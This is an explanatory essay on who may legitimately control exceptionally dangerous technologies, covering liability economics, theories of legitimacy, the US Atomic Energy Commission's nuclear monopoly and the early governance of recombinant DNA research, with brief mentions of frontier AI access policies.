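# Public-interest and commercial governance of exceptionally dangerous technologies

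## What makes control of a dangerous technology legitimate

A technology is exceptionally dangerous if its misuse or failure could cause harm far beyond what its owner could pay for or its users consented to. Nuclear reactors, synthetic DNA and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) arguably all fit this description. Many such technologies are also dual-use, meaning that the same capability can be used for both protection and attack. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in.

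Societies have controlled exceptionally dangerous technologies in very different ways. In 1946 the United States made atomic energy a government monopoly. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its Mythos models to users it chose itself. Both arrangements are answers to the question of who may decide who uses a capability that could harm people everywhere. A company that owns such a capability has the power to decide, but it may not have the right to decide on behalf of everyone at risk. That right is usually called legitimacy.

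### Why markets and liability fall short

For most products, nobody needs to ask what makes control legitimate, because buyers can refuse a product whose risks they dislike and sellers must pay damages to bystanders they injure. An old maxim of Roman law holds that whoever consented cannot claim damages, and this applies to buyers. The political scientist Scharpf (1998) cites the maxim in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* when he discusses government by consensus. Bystanders have not consented, so the law relies on liability to give sellers a reason to prevent harm to them.

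This works only as long as the seller can pay, as Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with only $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, since he loses everything either way. Lawyers call such a person judgment proof, and a firm can be too if the harm is large enough.

Take a firm worth $10 billion whose technology carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm.

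- Expected harm: 1/1,000 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.
- The firm's expected liability: at most 1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million.

The firm therefore bears 1% of the risk it creates, and other people bear the remaining 99%.

Shavell distinguishes two decisions that this distorts, whether to engage in the activity at all and how much care to take. If the technology would earn the firm $200 million, going ahead leaves the world $800 million worse off in expectation, yet the firm expects to gain $190 million. A safety measure that costs $50 million and halves the chance of disaster would avert $500 million of expected harm but save the firm only $5 million, so a firm that considered only its own finances would not buy it.

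In general, let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, *L* the harm and *y* the firm's assets, with *y* smaller than *L*. The efficient level of care minimises *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral firm that is liable whenever it causes harm minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. If it spends anything on care, it stops when one more dollar would save it only one dollar of expected liability. At that point, one more dollar would still avert *L/y* dollars of expected harm, which is $100 in the example. If the firm's assets are low enough, it takes no care.

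Some qualifications are in order. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm is liable only if it took less than proper care, because meeting the standard frees it from liability altogether. In the example this hardly helps: escaping all liability is worth at most $10 million to the firm, so it still has no financial reason to spend $50 million on meeting the standard. The firm's size matters more. With assets of $500 billion it would bear half of the risk, which is some reason to prefer that only very rich firms handle the most dangerous technologies, however awkwardly that sits with a wish for competition. (A firm's market value is probably a poor guide to what victims could collect, since much of it might vanish on the day of the accident.)

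A law could address this by requiring the firm to buy full insurance cover. The firm has little reason to buy it voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $1 billion here, and $990 million of that would pay for harm that the firm would never otherwise have to make good. Shavell finds that compulsory cover leads to proper care if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and price them. If the insurer cannot, compulsory cover makes matters worse, since the firm no longer has even its own assets at stake. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) draws the same distinction and warns that financial requirements of this kind may keep out firms with few assets that ought to be allowed in. For harm on the scale of $1 trillion, the insurer might be judgment proof as well.

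That leaves direct regulation of safety, which acts before the accident and does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run. With exceptionally dangerous technologies, injurers are unlikely to be able to pay for the harm, and often nobody would sue, since the victims of an epidemic or a cyberattack may never learn whose product made it possible. Both facts favour regulation. However, firms usually know more about the risk than regulators do, which favours leaving safety decisions to them. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), concludes that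 using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone.

So there is a good economic case for giving someone other than the firm a say in the decision, but it does not establish who that should be or what would entitle them to a say.

### Three sources of a right to decide

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two senses of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense when it actually has that right. A popular company might be legitimate only in the sociological sense. This section concerns the normative sense. If an institution has the right to rule, people have a reason to go along with its decisions, or at least not to obstruct them, even when they think a particular decision is wrong. It is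 not obvious why a hospital would have such a reason if a company refused it access to a protective tool, or why a bystander would if the company's customers endangered them.

Scharpf (2006), in *Problem Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU*, distinguishes two kinds of legitimacy for governments: input legitimacy, where decisions bind people because they respond to what those people want, and output legitimacy, where decisions bind people because they solve shared problems that people cannot solve alone. Scharpf adds that policies need stronger justification when more is at stake, so one that affects life, liberty or property requires a stronger argument than one that makes everybody slightly better off. By that measure, control over a technology that could kill very large numbers of people needs about as strong a justification as anything does. Bernstein (2015) notes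 in *Legitimacy in intergovernmental and non state global governance* that scholars have raised the same concerns about private and mixed public-private governance.

Scharpf insists that a claim to output legitimacy must point to structures and procedures that will *generally* keep decisions directed at the common interest, and not only to people's satisfaction with past results. This matters a great deal for rare disasters, because a careful firm and a fairly reckless one would both be likely to go ten years without an accident. If the firm in the example above ran its 1-in-1,000 risk every year, it would have a 99% chance of getting through a decade accident-free.

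Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, uses "throughput legitimacy" to mean the quality of the decision-making process that comes between the public's input and the eventual result. A plainer name is procedural legitimacy. She judges it by five criteria: efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness, and openness to consultation with interested groups.

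Schmidt and Scharpf differ on how far one kind of legitimacy can make up for a lack of another. Schmidt thinks that good results may compensate for a weak public say, and a strong public say for poor results. Scharpf doubts that strength in one dimension can ever fully replace the other. Their disagreement matters for any company that offers safety in return for being allowed to make decisions without outside interference. Where mistakes are irreversible, Scharpf's caution seems better founded, because people who gave up their say in exchange for good results cannot recover much by reclaiming it after the results turn bad. Schmidt is stricter than Scharpf about procedure. She thinks good procedure cannot rescue bad results or replace a missing public voice, while bad procedure can discredit both results and public participation. Writing a fair access policy and keeping to it is necessary,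 but it does not give a company the agreement of the people at risk.

### A standard for bodies that no electorate controls

Buchanan and Keohane's standard is especially useful for technologies whose effects cross borders, because global bodies have no link to the world's population comparable to the elections that link a government to its citizens. They wrote it for multilateral institutions such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because many states oppress their own citizens and have no legitimacy to confer. They also argue that global democracy is too demanding a requirement, because there is no worldwide public that could exercise it.

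Buchanan and Keohane's standard has three parts. The institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights. It should also meet three substantive tests: it does not persist in serious injustice, it provides benefits that no feasible alternative would provide significantly better, and its conduct matches its declared procedures and goals. Finally, it should give outsiders what they need to judge whether it meets these conditions and to contest the terms of its accountability. For Buchanan and Keohane, an institution's claim to legitimacy grows stronger as it meets more of the substantive tests and meets them more fully.

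Their requirement of openness rests on a comparison with used cars. A buyer who cannot see the state of the engine has reason to suspect a problem if the seller refuses to let an independent mechanic look. Similarly, an institution that persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it creates a presumption that it is not legitimate.

Full openness about a dangerous technology would itself be a hazard, since a published account of how a model breaks into networks is also a set of instructions. Buchanan and Keohane allow for some secrecy because they treat the presumption of transparency as very strong but rebuttable. A mechanic can inspect an engine and report that it is sound without publishing the design. A neutral third party, one that neither sells the technology nor answers to those who do, could do the same for a capability that has to stay secret.

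Applying this standard to companies stretches it somewhat, because no group of states set them up to govern anything. But Keohane later adapted it, in a lecture, to settings that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics. The world market for a new technology fits that description fairly well.

Institutions often pass one test of legitimacy and fail another. Schmidt's example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which had notable achievements in enlarging the European Union but resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting. The scandal over its procedures obscured its results. Buchanan and Keohane describe the World Bank as traditionally highly accountable to its biggest donor countries, with no assurance of a voice for the people who live under its rules. A company that is highly accountable to its shareholders is in much the same position.

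Control of a dangerous technology can likewise pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a company practises managed access, which means giving a dangerous tool only to vetted users under conditions. If its criteria are fair and no attack ever follows, the company does well on procedure and results, but the people it protects have had no say. Now suppose a country votes in a referendum to release the tool to everybody, and criminals use it to shut down hospitals abroad. The voters had their say, but the result was terrible and the foreign patients had no vote.

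### The case for private control, and the case against it

The argument for leaving control with the company begins with the point that the people who built a technology usually understand its failures best. Shavell's models treat the regulator's ignorance of risk as a real drawback. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that until recently governments learned of new frontier models only from public announcements, or when companies chose to notify them early.

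Companies also have the advantage of speed. Scharpf notes that each added safeguard against the abuse of power tends to give one more party the ability to block a decision, which reduces the capacity to act. When a customer misuses its product, a company can cut off access within the hour, whereas a public agency may have to give notice and hold a hearing first.

Companies can also impose the same conditions on customers in any country where they sell, while a state's power to compel stops at its border.

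These advantages are real, but they support less than they first appear to. A firm that knows how a technology fails does not thereby know how much risk strangers ought to bear, and it can share its technical knowledge with an inspector. Its reach across borders extends only to its own customers, so a rival that sells the same capability without conditions can undo the whole effort. An industry might respond with self-regulation, writing and applying its own rules. But Scharpf observes that self-governing associations either have very limited power over their members or exercise it "in the shadow of the state", whose laws they need when members will not comply. Self-regulation of a serious danger is therefore likely to need a public regulator, court or law that can compel compliance when the industry's own rules fail.

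The first objection to private control is that many of the people at risk have not consented to it. Customers consent by signing contracts and investors by buying shares, but the people who would suffer most from a disaster may have done neither, and may live in countries where the company has no office. Belfield thinks advanced AI could change society profoundly enough to require democratic consent, which no company can supply.

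Firms also have a conflict of interest, because the firm that judges whether a capability is safe enough to sell also profits from selling it and, given the judgment-proof problem, bears only part of the downside. Belfield adds that competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves put pressure on firms to release early. A firm may resist these pressures, and some of its staff may care a great deal about safety, but outsiders cannot reliably tell how long it will keep resisting.

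A final objection is that a closed commercial consortium, in which companies set their own membership and rules for a shared capability or risk, could use safety requirements to exclude rivals. A strict entry requirement might keep out careless firms, but it might equally keep out a careful newcomer with a cheaper product, and the members gain in both cases. If the reasons for refusing an applicant are confidential, as they may have to be when the subject is dangerous, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the refusal was meant to protect safety or to limit competition.

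### The case against state control

The objections to commercial control do not show that governments should simply take over, because the objections to state control are about as serious. State control has its own version of the judgment-proof problem, since officials do not pay damages for the disasters they permit.

Governments resort to secrecy most readily when a technology has military value. During the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme to build the atomic bomb, the government put much of the funding into a secret account that, as Belfield recounts, it hid from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. There was no public debate about testing or using the bomb. Although an elected government ran the project, almost none of the checks that make elected governments accountable were operating. Buchanan and Keohane's argument for openness fully applies here: better public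 discussion can remedy excessive transparency, but the public cannot respond to decisions it never hears about.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or auditor serves the firms it is meant to check. This can happen without bribery. A regulator that knows less than the firms must learn from them, and may come to see the risk as they do. The firms also care intensely about each rule and will argue over it for years, while each member of the public has only a small stake and little time. An auditor that depends on its client for next year's fee faces more direct pressure. Firms' greater knowledge is the best argument for private control, but it is also a reason to expect capture wherever a regulator has no expertise of its own.

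Powerful states can also influence how strictly an international body enforces its rules. Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that during the 1990s the IMF systematically relaxed enforcement of its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

Governments can also use a dangerous capability for partisan purposes. Whoever holds office could deny access to critics, favour companies that support the ruling party, or use the capability against domestic opponents. Democracies guard against this with courts and independent agencies. Scharpf points out, however, that an agency's independence generally rests on ordinary legislation, which a legislature can revoke. That power also keeps agencies answerable to voters, so eliminating the danger entirely would mean giving up some of that accountability.

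Finally, a government answers to its own citizens. Buchanan and Keohane consider it a deep flaw of existing democracies that they tend to disregard the legitimate interests of foreigners. In Scharpf's example, the German central bank could set interest rates with full democratic authority in Germany and cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised the choice. This mismatch between the people who authorise a decision and the people it affects is far worse when a technology has worldwide effects. Other states may also see a national programme as a threat and race to match it.

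Belfield has ranked private projects, a national project, and a partnership of companies and allied governments under American leadership as ways of building advanced AI. He places private projects first on feasibility but last on legitimacy, security and safety. The national project comes first on security but last on peacefulness and resistance to misuse. The allied partnership comes second on security, last on feasibility and first on everything else, including legitimacy. These are one researcher's judgments from September 2024, in a paper that favours the partnership, and he says himself that the field has no consensus. The rankings are still useful because they show that the most legitimate option may also be the least feasible.

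### Five questions for any arrangement

If neither ownership nor public office is enough by itself to make control legitimate, the details of an arrangement matter more than whether it is called private or public. Buchanan and Keohane suggest one useful division of labour: many independent groups outside an institution are best at monitoring it, and legislatures are better at imposing sanctions. Anyone assessing an arrangement for a dangerous technology can ask five questions about it.

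1. Who decides? The answer should name whoever can actually grant or refuse access, who may differ from whoever holds the formal authority.
2. Who bears the risk, and do they have a voice? This is the test of input legitimacy. It covers people abroad as well as citizens, and a voice counts for little if it comes after the decision.
3. Who checks? A checker needs access to the facts, enough expertise to understand them, and an income that does not depend on the answer.
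4. Who can compel? Someone must be able to stop a firm that refuses to stop, or an agency that exceeds its powers. If nobody can, the arrangement lasts only as long as its members find it convenient.
5. What resulted? The comparison should be with what a feasible alternative would have achieved. For rare catastrophes the absence of disaster is weak evidence, so it is better to look for things that happen more often, such as near misses, refused requests, faults that an inspector found, and whether anyone then corrected them.

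## Atomic energy as a government monopoly, 1945–1974

At the end of the Second World War the United States government owned every atomic bomb in existence and the factories that had made them. Until 1954 no American company could use atomic energy commercially, and from 1947 to early 1975 one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), ran the country's nuclear programme. This is probably the strongest historical case of public control over an exceptionally dangerous technology, since an elected government owned it outright, but it is less clear how much say the public had.

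### A plan for an international owner

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. They were David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, who chaired the group; J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb; and one executive each from New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed that an international authority own everything that could contribute to a bomb.

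The consultants had started with inspection, because most people who wanted to ban the bomb assumed that inspectors could enforce a ban. They concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. A uranium mine or a reactor is much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from ore to weapon and understand the work as well as the operators did. One plant for enriching uranium (concentrating the rare form used in bombs) might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that able scientists would take such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and might not recognise a factory built on an unfamiliar principle. Countries that suspected each other of cheating would also have a strong incentive to cheat first.

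The consultants therefore divided the field in two. They called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of three problems in making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and making a weapon from that. The authority alone would mine and refine uranium, enrich it, run the reactors that produce plutonium, and study atomic explosives. States and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors and, under some supervision, operate power stations on "denatured" fuel, which the authority had altered so that it would not readily explode. About half of all atomic power would still come from the authority's own plants, because only the dangerous reactors could make fuel for the safe ones.

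Ownership would make the inspectors' job easier because they would no longer have to work out anyone's intentions. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a warning sign, whatever its owner claimed. This relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, which gave the authority something scarce to own. The distinction between safe and dangerous was less secure. The consultants admitted that a country could remove the denaturant with enough technical effort, and they expected the distinction to change as the science advanced.

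### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept international ownership but added penalties for states that broke the rules, and he insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape them. The consultants had left such political questions to the negotiators. Decisions would be made by majority vote, outside the Security Council's control. *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (Nuremberg Media, 2021) notes that the United States had the majority.

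Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, with a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones first, and controls afterward. On 24 July he rejected the American plan outright. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the UN's atomic commission approved it anyway on 30 December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan also needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and it went no further.

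The order of the steps was probably the hardest problem. Acheson's committee had noted that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the new authority began work. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States kept the only bombs. The Soviet alternative would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether other countries were building them.

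Baruch's clause on the veto made agreement harder, but the plan probably would not have passed even without the clause. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks carefully but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American science during the war, had expected the American lead to last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

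### Soldiers or civilians

Meanwhile, Congress was deciding who should run the monopoly at home. In October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill that the War Department had drafted. It would have created a part-time commission on which serving military officers could sit, and set long prison terms for breaches of secrecy. May's committee at first held one day of hearings.

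Oppenheimer and several other senior scientists backed the bill, but many of their younger colleagues in Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos opposed it. They feared that military control would stifle research and make an international agreement less likely, and they formed associations that sent members to Washington to brief legislators and journalists. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a full-time civilian commission, which Truman came to support. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then strengthened the supporters of military control. The senators tightened the secrecy rules in McMahon's bill and added a committee of officers to advise the commission on military matters. Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

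The scientists had therefore prevailed on who would sit on the commission but largely lost on secrecy. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the government owned all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and the plants that made it in quantity. The law also made information about weapons, and about producing or using the material, secret from the moment anyone created it until the commission cleared it for release. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes this as a virtual government monopoly with no room for private commercial use.

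### Companies and the risk of an accident

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress allowed companies to build and own reactors under licence and gave them access to technical data. The government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. According to Walker and Wellock, nobody expected an immediate need for atomic power, and officials were more concerned that the Soviet Union would win a race to build power reactors and gain allies as a result.

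Companies responded cautiously because of the cost and the damage an accident might do. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover per reactor, far more than any other American industry could get, but reactor builders thought it too little. The chairman of Consolidated Edison, a New York utility, said his company would build its plant at Indian Point but would not load the fuel until the insurance question was settled. Francis McCune of General Electric told Congress in 1957 that without a government scheme his company would stop building the Dresden power station.

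The Price–Anderson Act of August 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers, and capped liability for one accident at the combined $560 million. The AEC had at first opposed a fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure somewhat arbitrarily, to avoid writing the industry a "blank check". If an accident had caused $2 billion of harm, $1.44 billion of it would have been above the cap.

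- Private insurers would have paid $60 million, or 3%.
- Taxpayers would have paid $500 million, or 25%.
- Victims would have borne the other $1.44 billion, or 72%, unless Congress chose to vote more money.

The companies would not accept open-ended liability for an accident, although they were willing to lose money on reactors to create a market. In 1963 General Electric sold a complete plant at a fixed price on which it expected a loss, and it and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped making such offers. Because of the judgment-proof problem, they could never have lost more than their assets in an accident, but they were apparently unwilling to risk even that.

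A company that wants a subsidy has reason to exaggerate its fears, so McCune's threat may overstate how risky General Electric thought reactors were. The limit on what insurers would cover is better evidence, because they would have earned premiums on a larger policy, though it may partly reflect how much capital they had. Either way, the liability cap left people living near a reactor with a risk that its owner and the insurers had both refused to take.

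### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act made the AEC responsible for making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power, and protecting the public from its hazards. Many AEC officials saw safety rules as a threat to their efforts to promote nuclear power. Commissioner Willard Libby said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the new industry at birth.

A dispute in 1956 showed how the AEC resolved the conflict. A group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that can make more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's own panel of outside experts reported that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC offered to show the report to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw it in Congress, only if the committee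 kept it confidential, and refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Before the AEC had ruled on the permit, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

The commissioners granted the permit by three votes to one, on condition that the company resolve the safety doubts before operating the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance admitted that they would not ordinarily grant a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting might delay "a very important program". Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though little radiation escaped. Anderson used the insurance bill to force some reforms. From 1957 the expert panel was established by law, the AEC had to publish its reports on licensing cases, and every reactor application required a public hearing. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them to save the bill.

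The same conflict returned on a larger scale when utilities began ordering much bigger reactors in the mid-1960s. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%. Engineers had realised that in a large reactor a melting core might break through the containment building, which they had treated as the final barrier. Safety now depended heavily on an emergency system that would flood the core with water, and almost nobody had tested one. The AEC nevertheless diverted money from research on these systems to breeder reactors.

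In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho finally ran small tests with an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the tests did not prove that real emergency cooling systems would fail. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public, and even from the Joint Committee, while it hurriedly wrote new rules. When the results became public, the AEC had to hold hearings that lasted 135 days, and some of its experts disagreed in public about whether the rules were good enough.

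### What secrecy hid

The AEC had good reason to keep bomb designs secret, but it also used secrecy to protect itself. The best evidence is the *ACHRE Report* (1995), by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The committee found that in 1947 the AEC decided to keep wartime experiments on people secret because it feared bad publicity and lawsuits, even where it did not expressly claim a risk to national security. Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994) quotes a 1947 AEC memo against releasing any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

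The experiments included injecting hospital patients with plutonium. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments records that one official, reviewing a report on the experiments for release, warned of a "devastating lawsuit". In the early 1970s, officials reportedly still cited the risk of bad publicity as a reason for withholding details. The AEC also denied that it experimented on humans while one of its divisions was advertising the success of such research, and researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants. In 1947 an AEC medical board made informed consent a condition for declassifying experiments, but it kept the requirement secret.

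A public agency was thus using its power to classify documents partly to keep victims from suing. But the committee found that since about 1950 officials had rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people, and that some leading advisers had warned early about the harm secrecy could do. It also thought the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the damage that secrecy and later dishonesty did to individuals, communities and the government, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

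### The case for the monopoly

There is still a serious case for the government monopoly. If the consultants of 1946 were right that peaceful and military work share most of their steps, then private mines and enrichment plants would have created the same inspection problem at home that the consultants feared abroad. Experience after 1954 gives this some support. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) cites an internal AEC study that found the protection of bomb-grade material in private hands "entirely inadequate" against theft. Companies also would not carry the risk of an accident, so probably only the state would have paid for the early research.

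The AEC was careful about some things. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases. The AEC's own expert panel was the first to raise the alarm about melting cores. No commercial reactor had caused a public disaster by 1974, but this is weak evidence, because there were only 43 and most had run for just a few years.

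The best argument for public ownership may be that outsiders could eventually force the AEC to change. Local protests helped stop a reactor in the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California. In 1971 environmental groups won a court ruling that the AEC had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to consider the environment. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, decided not to appeal and told nuclear companies that the AEC would no longer fight their battles.

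The public had a right to control the AEC through Congress, but in practice the AEC decided much of what Congress could see, which limited what outsiders could object to. Congress learned of the experts' doubts about the Detroit reactor because one commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed them while asking for money. The 1954 Act obliged the AEC to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed", but the AEC still withheld information about the Idaho tests.

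### Why Congress split the agency

Anderson's staff had considered separate agencies for promotion and regulation in 1956, but advised against them, mainly because they thought it would be hard to recruit qualified people for purely regulatory work. By 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations thought that keeping both jobs in one agency was worse. Regulation's share of what the AEC spent on developing and regulating civilian reactors had grown from 3.8% in 1969 to only 14% in 1974. Regulation employed 1,400 of the AEC's 7,439 staff.

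The committee also expected the job to become much bigger. Officials projected that the number of reactors would grow from 43 to 1,000 by the year 2000, and that they would produce 600,000 pounds of plutonium a year. The AEC conceded that skilled terrorists might build a bomb with 44 pounds.

Conflict of interest was one reason for splitting the AEC. Another was the energy crisis of 1973, which had made President Nixon eager for a single agency to develop new sources of energy, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious core for it. His administration's bill would have moved development out and left the regulators much as they were, under a new name. The Senate committee went further and gave the new regulator its own safety researchers, so that it would not depend on studies by the people promoting reactors.

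President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the AEC's two successor agencies to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the licensing and policing of commercial reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the rest, including the weapons programme. The Senate committee expected it to run that programme much as the AEC had and under the same security conditions.

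## Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge citizens' board in the 1970s

In 1974, while Congress was dividing up the AEC, biologists began to worry publicly about a danger in their own laboratories. Researchers had just learned to insert recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies the new DNA as it multiplies. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so an altered strain might spread with unpredictable effects. The work needed no scarce material like uranium that a government could own. For two years scientists largely set the safety rules themselves. Then the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed a say in those rules.

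### The moratorium and Asilomar

On 26 July 1974 eleven American scientists, some of whom had helped develop recombinant DNA techniques, published a letter in *Science*. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research might never happen. They also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to appoint a committee to write guidelines.

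Many scientists protested the moratorium, but everyone observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. That compliance is impressive because nobody could enforce the ban, although it had to hold for only seven months and few groups were yet ready to do the experiments it covered.

Paul Berg and two colleagues organised the meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 150 scientists came, along with some lawyers and journalists. They mostly discussed how, rather than whether, the research should proceed. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

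| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low risk | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a spray |
| Moderate risk | DNA from animal viruses, mammals and birds | Gloves, negative air pressure, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
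| High risk | Work that could create a severe hazard to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Deferred | DNA from highly dangerous germs; toxin genes; cultures above 10 litres that could make harmful products | No existing precautions were adequate |

The participants put most faith in the weakened bacteria, which they thought could make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Gloves and air locks work only if people use them properly, but a strain that dies outside the laboratory offers some protection even after a mistake. The organisers called the assignments provisional and expected to move experiments up or down as evidence came in.

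They also conceded that very little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists did not usually study the question and would need help from specialists in infection. The people who built the technology therefore understood only part of how it might fail, which weakens the usual argument for leaving safety to them.

### Guidelines from a funder

On 23 June 1976 the NIH released its guidelines, which drew heavily on Asilomar. The agency's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, made up mostly of biomedical researchers, had drafted them. The guidelines ranked laboratories from P1, with the fewest physical precautions, to P4, with the most, and set separate requirements for weakened organisms. They also required each institution to have its own biohazards committee, which universities now usually call a biosafety committee.

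This arrangement had a milder version of the AEC's conflict of interest. The NIH paid for the research that it regulated, and universities reviewed projects that brought them grants and prestige. In the spring of 1976 the MIT chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, surveyed 150 technicians, graduate students and others. The chapter reported poor safety training, a lack of clean places to eat and no system for enforcing safe practice. Campaigners ran the survey, so it may not be representative, but containment depended on these everyday conditions.

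### Experts policing themselves

The Boston chapter of Science for the People had no representative at Asilomar, but it sent an open letter arguing that the public had to take part in decisions like those made there. Botelho (2019), in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era*, notes that scholars have long criticised the conference as insular. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later statement that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", which suggests that the scientists were protecting their independence as well as the public.

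Critics also thought the conference's scope was too narrow. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaigning website GMWatch (2025), observed that the discussion excluded genetic intervention in humans and possible abuses of the research. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained in 1975 that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, according to Inf'OGM (2025), another critic of genetic engineering. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent and could have helped the others understand that threat.

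Asilomar's defenders can reply that it produced results quickly. The NIH had rules in place 23 months after the letter, while Congress never legislated on private recombinant DNA work. The scientists also held back their own experiments before anyone had shown that the work caused harm. The rules were also open to revision. The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977) reported that the NIH director held a public meeting in December 1977 to consider relaxing them, and that it drew an overflow crowd.

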